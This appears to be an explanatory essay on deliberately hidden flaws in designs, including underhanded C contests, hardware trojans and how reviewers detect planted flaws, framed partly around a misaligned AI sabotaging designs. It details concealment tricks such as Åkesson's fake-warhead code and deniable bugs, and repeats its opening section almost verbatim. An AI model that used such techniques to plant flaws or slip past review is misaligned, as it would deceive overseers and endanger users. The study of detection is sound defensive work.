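# Deliberately Hidden Flaws in Technical Designs: Underhanded Code, Hardware Trojans and AI Sabotage

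## What a planted flaw is and how its detection is measured

A planted flaw is a defect that someone deliberately puts into a design and disguises so that reviewers will miss it. The design may be a computer program, the plan of a chip or the drawing of a machine part. Source code that looks innocent and correct but does something malicious is called underhanded code. There are contests for writing it, and Schneier (2005), in *Underhanded C Contest*, described the aim of one as clear, readable code with hidden malicious behaviour. The equivalent in electronics is the hardware trojan, a malicious change to a chip or its design.

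A planted flaw has to sit in work that looks good enough to approve, so code that is merely hard to read does not count. Wheeler (2020) left such code out of *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, his survey for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, because a reviewer can refuse to trust a program just for being unreadable.

The same question arises with a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, because it could choose and disguise a flaw in a design much as a human saboteur can. Its users could review the design, or they could carry out a model audit, in which they examine the AI model itself for harmful aims or behaviour.

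### Accidental and planted flaws

In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) at the US Naval Research Laboratory collected 50 documented security flaws and asked how each one had entered the system. The answer affects what a defender should spend money on. If most flaws are accidents, more code review and testing may work reasonably well. If the serious ones are malicious, these measures are "much less likely to help", because somebody has hidden the flaws, whereas accidental flaws tend to survive in parts of a program that seldom run. Hiring trustworthy programmers and deliberately attacking the system to find weaknesses may then be a better use of the money. They based this argument on reasoning rather than measurement, and warned that their 50 cases were not a statistical sample.

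In an invented example of a hidden flaw, a program controls a boiler and opens a relief valve when the pressure passes 10 bar. Its author adds a routine that stamps each pressure reading with the number of minutes since the last restart and keeps the reading with the highest stamp. The minute counter only goes up to 65,535, so after about 45 days without a restart it returns to 0. Every new reading then has a lower stamp than the stored one, so the routine discards it and the program keeps using the pressure reading from day 45. If the pressure then rises above 10 bar, the valve stays shut.

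The trigger is the condition under which a planted flaw takes effect, here 45 days of continuous running. The payload is the harm the flaw does once triggered, here the valve's failure to open. *TrojanLoC* (2025), a paper on finding hardware trojans, uses the same two terms and sorts payloads by whether they change what a circuit does, leak information, stop the circuit from working or degrade its performance. Some planted flaws need no elaborate trigger. A bolt specified too small in a drawing is too weak from the first day, although the load that breaks it may come years later.

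The author of the boiler program had several freedoms that a careless programmer lacks, including the choice of where to put the flaw. Anderson, Irvine and Schell, in *Subversion as a Threat in Information Warfare*, point out that a saboteur can act while engineers are designing a system, while they are building it, or later, during distribution and maintenance. They think a flaw in the design has the best chance of surviving later patches, since the saboteur can propose something that looks sound but contains a subtle weakness. The flaw can be small. Anderson's demonstration spread eleven lines of code across several places in the Linux operating system, and a single corrupted network packet switched them on or off. In chips, according to *TrojanLoC*, saboteurs often favour small modules with little activity, which simulation and testing cover less.

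Unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, a well-funded saboteur can also test a flaw in private and revise it until it gets past the reviewers' tools. Haider, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Detection*, argue that methods which claim to catch every publicly available example of a hardware trojan can still fail against new ones, because an adversary need not use the published examples. Results on those examples may therefore overstate how well a method would detect a new trojan.

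A planted flaw can also escape ordinary tests by staying dormant until a rare trigger occurs. Anderson and colleagues borrow an illustration from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, a sealed box that adds two 72-bit numbers. There are $2^{72} \times 2^{72} = 2^{144}$ possible pairs of numbers, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take more than $10^{26}$ years, and the box's author could make it give a wrong sum for any one of them. Anderson and colleagues conclude that security tests are worthless for showing that a system contains no planted flaw. That seems right when only the author knows the trigger, but it is too strong for planted flaws in general. Running the boiler program for 46 days and then raising the pressure, for example, would expose its flaw.

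Finally, the author can make the flaw look like a mistake. Honest programmers also write counters that are too small. A planted flaw has plausible deniability if, when found, it passes for an honest mistake. In *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems*, Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) treat plausible deniability as a matter of degree and illustrate it with a real error. From September 2006 to May 2008, operating systems based on Debian, a version of Linux, contained a damaged copy of the encryption library OpenSSL. A maintainer had removed some lines because his debugging tools flagged them as probable bugs. His edit left the library's random-number generator with 15 bits of unpredictability, or 32,768 possibilities, few enough for an attacker to try them all. He appears to have done this by accident, but a saboteur could have made the same edit and given the same explanation.

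### What a seeded-flaw experiment measures

Known cases of sabotage cannot show what share of planted flaws reviewers catch, because nobody counts the flaws that reviewers never found. In a seeded-flaw experiment, organisers plant known flaws and count how many of them reviewers find. The share found is the detection rate. The group that plants the flaws or attacks is the red team, and the group that tries to find or stop them is the blue team.

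Radiology uses the same method. In *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*, researchers produced phantoms, which are artificial stand-ins for a patient's neck, some with lesions and some without. Because the researchers had put the lesions there, they knew each one's position, size and shape. Readers of the scans rated their confidence that a lesion was present and drew its outline. The researchers could then score the ratings against the truth and, separately, check whether the outline overlapped the real lesion by at least half.

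A detection rate of 50% can mean that ten of twenty reviewers found the same flaw, which mostly reflects how hard that flaw was to find, or that one reviewer found five of ten flaws, which mostly reflects that reviewer's ability. Small samples can also make reviewers look better than they are. Reviewers who miss a quarter of such flaws on average would still find all ten in a set of ten about one time in eighteen, if each find is independent of the others.

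The rate also covers only the kinds of flaws that the red team thought of, so the argument of Haider and colleagues applies here. A perfect score on known examples is good evidence that a method detects those examples, but weaker evidence that it would detect a flaw planted by someone who has studied them and wants to do something else.

Even with equally clever flaws, differences in the review can make two detection rates incomparable:

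- Whether reviewers know that a flaw exists. Someone who knows there is one can keep looking until it turns up, while someone doing a routine check will probably stop once the work looks fine.
- How much material they must read. One flaw in 200 lines of code is a different problem from the same flaw in 200,000.
- What time and tools they have. An hour with a printout and a month with automated analysis are both "review".
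- Whether they have a trusted reference, a version known to be sound, against which they can compare the suspect version. With one, they can look for differences. Without one, they have to work out what the design should have been.

Good studies report the conditions of the search. *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* reports that the readers did not know how many cases were abnormal, had no earlier images of the same patients, could zoom and adjust the pictures, and had unlimited time. Someone told only that experts found 70% of the flaws would not know what kind of search that figure measured.

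When a detection tool learns from examples, its score can also depend on which examples it was trained on. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, studied programs that look for trojans in netlists, which are lists of a chip's logic gates and the connections between them. Their 16 netlists came from only five original circuits, so many were near-copies of one another with different trojans inserted. They kept the detectors and their settings the same and changed only which netlists were used for training and which for testing. The detectors ranked the malicious gates markedly better when they had been trained on other versions of the same circuit. Two papers that divide the netlists differently could therefore correctly report very different scores for the same detector.

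A trusted reference helps only if it is trustworthy. Schneier and colleagues point out that proving an encryption program matches a reference version means little if the reference itself contains a backdoor, a hidden way past the security. One of their cases is Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers that the US standards agency NIST adopted. The alleged weakness lay in default values that the standard itself supplied, so checking an implementation against the standard would not have revealed it.

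### Four outcomes of a review

Reports often say that reviewers "found" a planted flaw, and the word can cover four different outcomes. In the boiler example they are:

1. Suspecting the design. The reviewer says that something is wrong with the controller, perhaps because the time-stamping routine seems unnecessary, but cannot say what.
2. Locating a flaw. The reviewer points at the minute counter and explains what happens after 45 days.
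3. Finding every flaw. The reviewer also finds whatever else the author hid, for instance in the routine that sounds the alarm.
4. Recognising intent. The reviewer concludes that the author made the counter too small on purpose.

People can correctly suspect that a design contains a flaw and still be unable to locate it. Anderson and colleagues report that, in demonstrations in the early 1970s, the manufacturer of a computer system could not locate some planted flaws even after being told that they were there and how they worked. Medical researchers measure detection and location separately for a similar reason. In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, people saw X-ray images for as little as a quarter of a second, and on some trials they correctly reported a mass but could not say where it was. *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications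 on Screening Mammograms* scores the share of cancer cases that readers rated as suspicious separately from the share of lesions they marked in the right spot.

For software, a detection standard can require more than the flaw's location. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, count a backdoor as detected only when the analyst has recovered both the trigger and the payload and shown how the trigger leads to the payload. By that standard, a reviewer who only marks the minute counter as suspicious has not detected a backdoor. The definition is demanding, but an analyst who meets it can repair the design.

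Finding every flaw is much harder than finding a typical one. Suppose a design contains five planted flaws and a reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each one, independently. The chance of finding all five is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. The independence assumption can make this estimate too low or too high. If all five flaws use the same trick, a reviewer who spots it once may find all five, but a reviewer who doesn't know the trick may miss them all.

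The literature appears to disagree about whether a flaw's intent can be identified. Landwehr and colleagues accepted that a malicious flaw could be disguised as an accident, but expected to tell the two apart in practice, since nobody mistakenly writes a Trojan horse (a program that poses as a useful service and abuses the rights of whoever runs it). Thomas and Francillon hold that technical evidence alone cannot distinguish a deniable backdoor from an accidental vulnerability. I think the two positions mostly concern different flaws.

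## What a planted flaw is and how its detection is measured

A planted flaw is a defect that someone puts into a design on purpose and disguises so that reviewers will miss it. The design may be a computer program, the plan of a chip or the drawing of a machine part. In software, this is called underhanded code, which is source code that looks innocent and correct but does something malicious. There are contests for writing it, and *Underhanded C Contest* (Schneier, 2005) described the aim of one as clear, readable code with hidden malicious behaviour. The equivalent in electronics is the hardware trojan, a malicious change to a chip or its design.

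A planted flaw has to sit in work that looks good enough to approve, so code that is merely hard to read does not count. Wheeler (2020) excluded such code from *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, his survey for the Institute for Defense Analyses (a US research organisation), because a reviewer can refuse to trust a program simply for being unreadable.

The same question arises with a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend), because it could choose and disguise a design flaw much as a human saboteur can. Its users could review the design or carry out a model audit, which investigates the AI model itself for harmful aims or behaviour.

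### Accidental and planted flaws

In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) at the US Naval Research Laboratory collected 50 documented security flaws and asked how each had entered the system. The answer affects what a defender should spend money on. If most flaws are accidents, more code review and testing may work reasonably well. If the serious ones are malicious, these measures are "much less likely to help", and it may be more effective to hire trustworthy programmers and to attack the system deliberately in search of weaknesses. The reasoning is that accidental flaws tend to survive in parts of a program that seldom run, whereas malicious flaws survive because somebody hid them. This was reasoning rather than measurement, and the researchers warned that their 50 cases were not a statistical sample.

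In an invented example of a hidden flaw, a program controls a boiler and opens a relief valve when the pressure passes 10 bar. Its author adds a routine that stamps each pressure reading with the number of minutes since the last restart and keeps the reading with the highest stamp. The minute counter only goes up to 65,535, so after about 45 days without a restart it returns to 0. Every new reading now has a lower stamp than the stored one, so the routine discards it. The program keeps using the reading from day 45, and the valve stays shut even if the pressure rises above 10 bar.

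The trigger is the condition under which a planted flaw takes effect, here 45 days of unbroken running. The payload is the harm the flaw does once triggered, here the valve failing to open. *TrojanLoC* (2025), a paper on finding hardware trojans, uses the same two terms and sorts trojans by whether they change what a circuit does, leak information, stop the circuit working or degrade its performance. Some planted flaws don't need an elaborate trigger. For example, a bolt specified too small in a drawing is too weak from the first day, although the load that breaks it may come years later.

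The saboteur who wrote the boiler program had several freedoms that a careless programmer lacks, including the choice of where to put the flaw. Anderson, Irvine and Schell, in *Subversion as a Threat in Information Warfare*, write that a saboteur can act while a system is being designed or built, or later, during distribution and maintenance. They think a flaw in the design itself has the best chance of surviving later patches, since the saboteur can propose something that looks sound but contains a subtle weakness. The flaw can also be small. Anderson's demonstration added eleven lines of code, spread across several places in the Linux operating system, and a single corrupted network packet switched them on or off. In chips, according to *TrojanLoC*, saboteurs often favour small modules with little activity, where simulation and testing cover less.

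A well-funded saboteur can also prepare for the review by testing and revising a flaw in private until it gets past the reviewers' tools, which people who make honest mistakes don't do. Haider, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Detection*, argue that methods said to catch every publicly available hardware trojan can still fail against new ones, because an adversary need not stick to the published examples.

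A planted flaw can also escape ordinary tests by staying dormant until a rare trigger occurs. Anderson and colleagues use an example from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, a sealed box that adds two 72-bit numbers. There are $2^{144}$ possible pairs of numbers, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. A tester who tried a billion pairs a second would need more than $10^{26}$ years to try them all, and an author who wanted a single wrong sum could attach it to any pair. Anderson and colleagues conclude that security tests are worthless for showing that a system contains no planted flaw. That seems right for a trigger that only its author knows, but it is too strong for planted flaws in general. Running the boiler program for 46 days and then raising the pressure, for example, would expose its fault.

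Finally, the author can give the flaw plausible deniability, which means that if the flaw is found, it passes for an honest mistake. Honest programmers also write counters that are too small, for example. *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) treats deniability as a matter of degree and illustrates it with a real error. From September 2006 to May 2008, operating systems based on Debian, a version of Linux, contained a damaged copy of the encryption library OpenSSL. A maintainer had removed some lines because his debugging tools flagged them as probable bugs. His edit left the library's random-number generator with 15 bits of unpredictability, or 32,768 possibilities, few enough for an attacker to try them all. He appears to have done it by accident, but a saboteur could have made the same edit and given the same explanation.

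### What a seeded-flaw experiment measures

The detection rate is the share of planted flaws that reviewers find. Known cases of real sabotage cannot establish this rate, because nobody counts the flaws that reviewers never found. In a seeded-flaw experiment, organisers plant known flaws and count the ones that reviewers find. The red team plants the flaws or carries out the attacks, and the blue team tries to find or stop them.

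Radiology uses the same method. In *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*, researchers made phantoms, which are artificial stand-ins for a patient's neck, some with lesions and some without. They knew each lesion's position, size and shape because they had put it there. Readers of the scans rated their confidence that a lesion was present and drew its outline. The researchers could then compare the ratings with whether a lesion was actually present and, separately, check whether the outline overlapped the actual lesion by at least half.

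A detection rate of 50% can mean that ten of twenty reviewers found the same planted flaw, which mostly measures how hard that flaw was to find. It can also mean that one reviewer found five of ten flaws, which mostly measures that reviewer's skill. A small set of flaws can also make a reviewer look better than they are. A reviewer who misses a quarter of such flaws on average would still find all of them in a set of ten about one time in eighteen, if each find is independent of the others.

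The rate also covers only the kinds of flaws the red team thought of, which is why the argument of Haider and colleagues matters here. A perfect score on known examples is good evidence about detecting those examples, but weaker evidence about detecting flaws planted by an author who has studied them and wants to do something else.

Even with equally clever flaws, differences in the review can make two detection rates incomparable:

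- Whether reviewers know that a flaw exists. Someone who knows there is one can keep looking until it turns up, while someone doing a routine check will probably stop once the work looks fine.
- How much material they must read. One flaw in 200 lines of code is a different problem from the same flaw in 200,000.
- What time and tools they have. An hour with a printout and a month with automated analysis both go by the name of review.
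- Whether they have a trusted reference, a version known to be sound, against which they can compare the suspect version. With one, they can look for differences. Without one, they have to work out what the design should have been.

Good studies report the conditions of the search. *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* states that the radiologists did not know how many cases were abnormal, had no earlier images to compare, could zoom and adjust the pictures, and had unlimited time. If a study reported only that experts found 70% of the flaws, its readers would not know what kind of search it had measured.

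The score of a detector that learns from examples can also depend on how the examples are divided between training and testing. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, studied programs that look for trojans in netlists, which are lists of a chip's logic gates and the connections between them. Their 16 netlists came from only five original circuits, so many were near-copies with different trojans inserted. They kept the detectors and settings the same and changed only how they divided the data. The detectors ranked the malicious gates markedly better when they had already learned from other versions of the same circuit, so two papers could report very different scores for the same detector and both be correct.

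A trusted reference helps only if it is sound. Schneier and colleagues point out that proving an encryption program matches a reference version means little if the reference contains a backdoor, a hidden way past the security. One of their cases is Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers that the US standards agency NIST adopted. The alleged weakness lay in default values that the standard supplied, so an implementation could have matched the standard perfectly and still had the weakness.

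### Four outcomes of a review

Reports often say that reviewers "found" a planted flaw, and the word can cover four different outcomes. In the boiler example they are:

1. Suspecting the design. The reviewer thinks that something is wrong with the controller, perhaps because the time-stamping routine seems unnecessary, but cannot say what.
2. Locating a flaw. The reviewer points at the minute counter and explains what happens after 45 days.
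3. Finding every flaw. The reviewer also finds whatever else the author hid, for instance in the routine that sounds the alarm.
4. Recognising intent. The reviewer concludes that the author made the counter too small on purpose.

Reviewers can correctly suspect a flaw and still fail to find it. Anderson and colleagues report that in demonstrations in the early 1970s, the manufacturer of a computer system could not locate some planted flaws even after being told that they existed and how they worked. Medical researchers measure detection and location separately for similar reasons. In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, some viewers saw an image for only a quarter of a second, and on some trials people correctly reported a mass but put it in the wrong place. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* measures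 the share of cancer cases that readers rated as suspicious separately from the share of lesions they marked in the right spot.

For software, detection can require more than locating the flaw. *Backdoors*, by Thomas and Francillon, proposes that an analyst has detected a backdoor only after recovering both the trigger and the payload and showing how the trigger leads to the payload. A reviewer who only marks the minute counter as odd would not meet this standard. The standard is demanding, but someone who meets it probably knows enough to repair the design.

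Finding every flaw is much harder than finding a typical one. If a design contains five planted flaws and a reviewer has an independent 80% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all five is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. The chances may well not be independent, though. If all five flaws use the same trick, a reviewer may find all of them or none, depending on whether they recognize it.

Researchers differ on whether intent can be established, mostly because they are discussing different flaws. Landwehr and colleagues accepted that someone could disguise a malicious flaw as an accident but expected to tell the two apart in practice, since nobody is likely to write a Trojan horse (a program that poses as a useful service and abuses the rights of whoever runs it) by mistake. Thomas and Francillon hold that a deniable backdoor and an accidental vulnerability are indistinguishable on technical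 evidence alone. A secret password in a login routine has no innocent explanation, and Thomas and Francillon also class it as intentional, but an undersized counter could be a mistake. To judge intent in a case like the counter, a reviewer has to look outside the design, for instance at the record of who changed the code and whether there was a legitimate reason for the change. Thomas and Francillon concede that such evidence rests on human intuition and falls short of proof.

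The outcome that matters depends on what the reviewers can do next. If they can discard the design and get another from someone else, suspicion is enough. If they have to build this one, they need to find every flaw that could do serious harm, and can leave intent for later. If they are deciding whether to accept the same author's next design, intent may matter more than the flaw.

### False alarms

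A detection rate means little without the number of false alarms, which are sound parts of a design that a reviewer or tool reports as flawed. For example, a reviewer who marks every line of a program as suspicious achieves a detection rate of 100%.

The problem is worst when flaws are rare, as planted flaws usually are. The netlists that Xiao and colleagues used contain 49,124 gates, of which 340, or 0.69%, belong to trojans. A hypothetical detector that flags 90% of the trojan gates and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones would produce 306 correct alarms and about 2,440 false ones, so only one flagged gate in nine would be malicious. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the sound gates, it would produce about 49 false alarms, and six flagged gates in seven would be malicious. Engineers could work with the second list much more easily, but the detection rate is 90% in both cases.

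Reviewers who report flaws on weaker suspicion usually miss fewer of them but raise more false alarms. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* describes the standard way to show this trade-off. Observers rate how likely it is that each image contains a lesion, and researchers plot the share of true lesions caught against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect performance. A single detection rate gives at most one point on the curve, so it reveals little about the curve's shape.

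Outside pressure can also move the cut-off. *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* reports that when readers were limited to recalling 15% or 10% of cases, both the share of cancers they caught and the share of healthy cases they cleared changed. Design reviewers also work under limits, since somebody has to investigate each alarm. Wheeler quotes a paper on coding rules for critical systems, which says that people looking for ordinary bugs usually tolerate missed bugs and dislike false alarms. Someone who fears sabotage may prefer to tolerate false alarms and avoid missed flaws, because a missed flaw could be the one the saboteur was relying on.

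Large designs contain accidental flaws as well as planted ones, and a careful reviewer may report some that the organisers didn't know about. If the organisers score every report against their own list, they will count these real defects as false alarms. To avoid this, they must check each unexpected report on its merits, which takes time.

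## Contests in writing innocent-looking malicious code

Since 2004, people have entered underhanded code in several programming contests held for that purpose. Entrants publish their work, which saboteurs rarely do, and often explain the trick. The entries show in detail how people hide flaws, but they are much weaker evidence of how often reviewers find them.

### The Obfuscated V Contest

In October 2004, shortly before the US presidential election, Daniel Horn started the earliest such contest that Wheeler could find. Horn (2004) wrote in *Obfuscated Vote Counting Contest* that he got the idea from scandals over electronic voting and from an older contest for deliberately unreadable programs in C, a widely used programming language. He wanted C code that appeared correct but miscounted votes.

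The program had to read a string of letters and count each K as a vote for Kerry, each B for Bush, each N for Nader and anything else as "Other". Horn supplied a correct program as a starting point, and entrants had to make it favour a candidate, either always or only from election day, 2 November. Under the rules in Horn's *The Obfuscated V contest* (2004), the organisers would run the date-triggered programs on 1 November, when they had to count correctly. The next day, judges would read all the code and pick the program in each category that looked most correct, which would win if it then miscounted.

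Paul Parkanzky won the date-triggered category. His program wrote text into a space that was too small for some dates, because "second" is a letter longer than "first" or "third". On 2 November the text overran the space and skewed the result towards Bush.

Michal Zalewski won the other category with a program that gave Bush a tenth of the votes. He used a macro, a named piece of text that the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a running program) pastes in wherever the name occurs. The program stored the voter's choice in a variable called t, but the macro contained a second variable also called t. One time in ten, the pasted code used its own t and added the vote to the first total in the table.

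### The Underhanded C Contest

Scott Craver, a computer-security researcher at Binghamton University, took up Horn's idea in 2005, according to *International contest asks hackers to write 'evil' code* (2015), a news release from his university. His Underhanded C Contest ran from 2005 to 2009 and from 2013 to 2015, with a new task each time. In its *FAQ*, he attributes the contest to his interest in "deception and counterdeception". The first task, Schneier reported, was covert fingerprinting. In 2013 entrants had to write code that measured how closely two people were connected in a social network but let an attacker pass for a close friend of strangers. In 2014 they wrote surveillance code for a messaging site, and the code had to secretly alert the people under surveillance.

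Short, readable programs scored higher because bugs are harder to hide in them. A visual trick, such as a letter l that passes for the digit 1, could score as well as an obscure technical one. Entries also scored higher if they looked innocent in an editor with syntax highlighting, and if the bug had plausible deniability. *The 7th Underhanded C Contest is now Open* (Craver, 2014) calls this deniability "particularly crucial" for the surveillance task, because a programmer caught leaking on purpose would be in serious trouble.

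One entry from that year shows how little a deniable bug needs. Lena Olson's program rounded the time of a user's last activity to a whole second, supposedly to avoid leaking information. Times below half a second rounded down and times above it should have rounded up, with exact ties going to the nearest even number. But Olson wrote half a second as 5,000,000 microseconds instead of 500,000. No fraction of a second is that large, so every time in the upper half went to the nearest even number. Half of the times in the lower half are even too, so a user under surveillance would see an even number with probability

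$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

Users could send repeated messages to work out with decent confidence whether somebody was archiving their messages. Craver (2015), in *2014 Winners*, thought a reader might miss the extra zero and, if they noticed it, would certainly take it for an innocent error. By contrast, a 2013 entry by Daniel Hartmeier used an obsolete feature of C to turn what looked like part of a comment into live code. Craver liked it but judged that anyone who noticed the line would know at once that it was intentional.

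The 2014 winner, Karen Pease, hid her flaw in the code that kept an audit record. Her program checked for leap years with a standard macro that looks like an ordinary function. Pease put an instruction to log the year in the macro's input. A function would have run that instruction once, but the macro's text repeats its input three times, so the program could log the year up to three times. A pointless-looking check for clock errors reset the year to 0, a value that makes all three copies run. The extra records overran the space for the log, and the program ended up erasing the account-creation date of the user under surveillance. Each piece has a plausible purpose, and a reviewer would have to know the macro's exact text to see how they combine.

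### A fake warhead in 66 lines

The 2015 task was about nuclear disarmament. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the threat of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, sponsored the contest and helped design the problem. In the scenario, two countries agree to destroy warheads, and inspectors want to check that each object contains fissile material such as plutonium. A gamma-ray scan could show this, but it would also reveal secrets about the weapon, so the countries agree on a program that compares the scan with a reference and outputs only yes or no.

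A scan is a list of counts, one for each band of gamma-ray energy, and different materials produce peaks in different bands. The entrants had to write comparison code that generally worked properly but reported a match for a fake under conditions that the host country could arrange. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* states that no standards existed for writing or reviewing code for arms-control verification.

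Linus Åkesson, a Swedish programmer, won the contest with a 66-line program. He published it in *Faking Fissile Material* (Åkesson, 2016) with two documents, one presenting the program as innocent and the other explaining the trick.

In the innocent account, the program first checks that the object emits enough gamma radiation in total. It then smooths both scans, takes the differences between neighbouring bands and smooths again, which leaves mostly the peaks. Finally it treats the two lists as vectors $A$ and $B$ and measures the angle between them:

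$$\cos\theta = \frac{A}{\lVert A\rVert} \cdot \frac{B}{\lVert B\rVert}$$

If the peaks line up and have the same relative heights, the result is 1. Åkesson tested the program on 1,000 pairs of scans of the same artificial material and 1,000 pairs of scans of different materials, and suggested accepting any object that scored 0.6 or above. These are all normal steps in comparing spectra.

Åkesson split the program into three files: a main file, a file that calculates the angle, and a short file of shared definitions. The flaw is that the angle file lacks the line that would include the shared definitions. In those definitions, which the main file does include, `float_t` means a number that takes up 8 bytes of memory. Normally the compiler would stop at an unknown name, but `float_t` is also a standard name in C's mathematics library, which the angle file includes because it needs square roots.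 In that library, on most machines, `float_t` means a 4-byte number.

The main file therefore passes a list of 8-byte numbers, which the angle file reads as 4-byte numbers. If the scan has 1,000 bands, the list fills 8,000 bytes. The angle file reads 1,000 numbers of 4 bytes each, so it reads only the first 4,000 bytes, which hold the first 500 bands, and ignores the right half of the scan.

It also misreads the left half, treating each 8-byte number as two 4-byte numbers. Gamma-ray counts are whole numbers, and Åkesson assumed that they stay below about a million. The significant digits of such a number fit into the first half of its 8 bytes, so the second half contains only zeros. Every second value in the misread list is therefore 0 in both the test scan and the reference, and these zeros don't affect the angle. Åkesson designed the smoothing to preserve the zeros. For example, it averages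 over 16 bands, because dividing by a power of two adds no extra digits in binary.

The other values survive in a distorted form. An 8-byte number uses 11 bits for its exponent, which sets its rough size, and a 4-byte number uses 8. Reading an 8-byte number as a 4-byte one cuts the last three bits off the exponent. This divides the exponent by eight, which is roughly the same as taking the eighth root of the number. For example, 10 becomes about 2.6 and 1,000 becomes about 4.5, so a hundredfold difference shrinks to less than twofold. The comparison still depends on where the peaks are, but hardly on how tall they are.

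A cheating country could exploit both errors at once. It would put a little fissile material in the fake, enough to produce peaks in the right places on the left of the spectrum, and add another radioactive substance with a strong peak on the right. The added substance gets the fake past the check on total radiation, which reads the numbers correctly, but the angle calculation never reaches that substance's peak. Åkesson generated 1,000 fakes with 10% of the real material and 90% of something else. Many failed, but a country needs only one mixture that works and can test as many as it likes in private. One that he shows would pass at any threshold up to 0.72, above the recommended 0.6.

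A reader could easily miss this because each file makes sense on its own. The definition of `float_t` carries a comment about the desired precision, so a reader who sees it will probably assume it applies everywhere. To find the error, the reader must notice that a line is missing and know that an obscure standard type has the same name. There is nothing to find in the rest of the code, which Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, gave as one reason for choosing the entry. Ordinary tests with real and unrelated materials would also look fine. If an inspector did find the flaw, the programmer could say he forgot to include a file, which is a common mistake.

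### Wheeler's test of simple countermeasures

If contest entries rely on the same few tricks, a reviewer could look for those tricks without having to understand every program. About a third of the more than 40 entries in 2015 used the same trick. They caused a calculation such as 0 divided by 0, which gives a special value called "not a number". This value never counts as less than another number, so a program that rejects a warhead only if its score is below a threshold will accept one with no valid score.

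Wheeler's 2020 study tested the idea on the Obfuscated V entries. Horn had published 41 of them with a one-sentence explanation of each. Wheeler looked for the exact lines that did the damage and found that four explanations were wrong, misleading or lacked the attack code:

- Horn had blamed Ryan Cumings's program on a swap of the letter O and the digit 0. The swap is there, but the miscount comes from a different operation that sends every vote to one of the first two rows of the table.
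- Travis Fisher's code is sound. His attack was in the command that compiled it, and the page had not recorded the command. Horn later supplied a substitute.
- Geir Thomassen's program, as published, contains no attack. Wheeler left it out, which gave him 40 entries.
- The explanation of Brad Grzesiak's program said "gets instead of equals". C has a function called `gets`, which the program never uses. Horn probably meant that it uses `=`, which stores a value, where it should use `==`, which compares two.

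Wheeler concluded from this that a flaw can be hard to find even for someone who knows that the code is malicious and has a hint about why. Fisher's case also shows that reviewing the code alone may not be enough, because compiling the same files with a different command would produce a program that isn't malicious.

Of the 40 entries, 25 used one of five kinds of trick: reading or writing outside the proper area of memory, misusing macros, confusing similar characters, hiding code in a comment, or swapping `=` and `==`. Wheeler then picked five countermeasures. The counts below come from his entry-by-entry appendix and add up to more than 30 because two countermeasures caught some of the same entries.

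| Countermeasure | Entries caught | How Wheeler decided |
|---|---|---|
| Run the program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports improper use of memory | 5 | Mostly by reasoning about what the tool would do |
| Allow macros only where nothing else works, and under strict rules | 9 | By reading the code |
| Forbid names containing a lowercase l or a capital O that a reader could confuse with 1 or 0 | 8 | By judging whether a tool, if somebody wrote one, would object |
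| Use an editor that colours comments, and reformat the code so that no line can leave a comment once it has entered one | 2 | By reading the code |
| Compile with many of the warnings of gcc, a standard C compiler, switched on | 15 | By running gcc on every entry |

Together they caught 30 entries, or 75%. They should also have caught Kristian Nielsen's entry, which was indented so that an instruction inside a loop seemed to come after the loop. gcc has a warning for this, but it failed because of a bug in the compiler, which Wheeler reported. He judged that six of the other nine entries they missed would look suspicious to a human reader, for instance because they repeated code for no good reason.

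The remaining three entries each contained a rather ordinary mistake. Matthew Russotto's program cleared only part of a table because it used the size of a different one. Robert Seace's program read a list of large numbers as if it were a list of single bytes, which is close to what Åkesson did eleven years later. Jared Sohn's program checked for a lowercase n twice instead of checking for n and N. Wheeler thought that further compiler warnings could catch Seace's and Sohn's mistakes, and that more advanced checks or extra human review could catch Russotto's.

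The three programs did not impress the contest's judges much, scoring 5.3, 4.3 and 3.7 out of 10, but gcc's warnings caught both winners. The judges also rewarded creativity, so the scores don't purely measure how well a flaw was hidden. Still, the tricks people admire don't always seem to avoid compiler warnings, and an ordinary typing error can do better. All three programs miscount on any date, though, and Wheeler notes that good tests would expose every entry of that kind. A mock election with known votes would probably have caught the flaws that his five countermeasures missed.

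### How far the 75% can be trusted

Wheeler chose the countermeasures after studying the attacks. He anticipates the complaint that this is unfair and replies that he only wanted to show that a small set of simple measures can often catch underhanded code. That is a reasonable defence of the modest claim, but it doesn't support expecting the same five measures to catch 75% of the flaws somebody else plants.

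The number also depends on what counts as a catch. Wheeler says he ran only one of the countermeasures, the compiler warnings, on all 40 entries, and they flagged 15. He judged that the other countermeasures would raise the total to 30. A working compiler would make it 31, and he thought six more entries looked suspicious, which brings it to 37. His headline conclusion that only 7.5% of the entries would go undetected therefore depends heavily on the opinion of one expert who already knew where the flaws were. Two of the entries were his own, and he classed one of them as suspicious.

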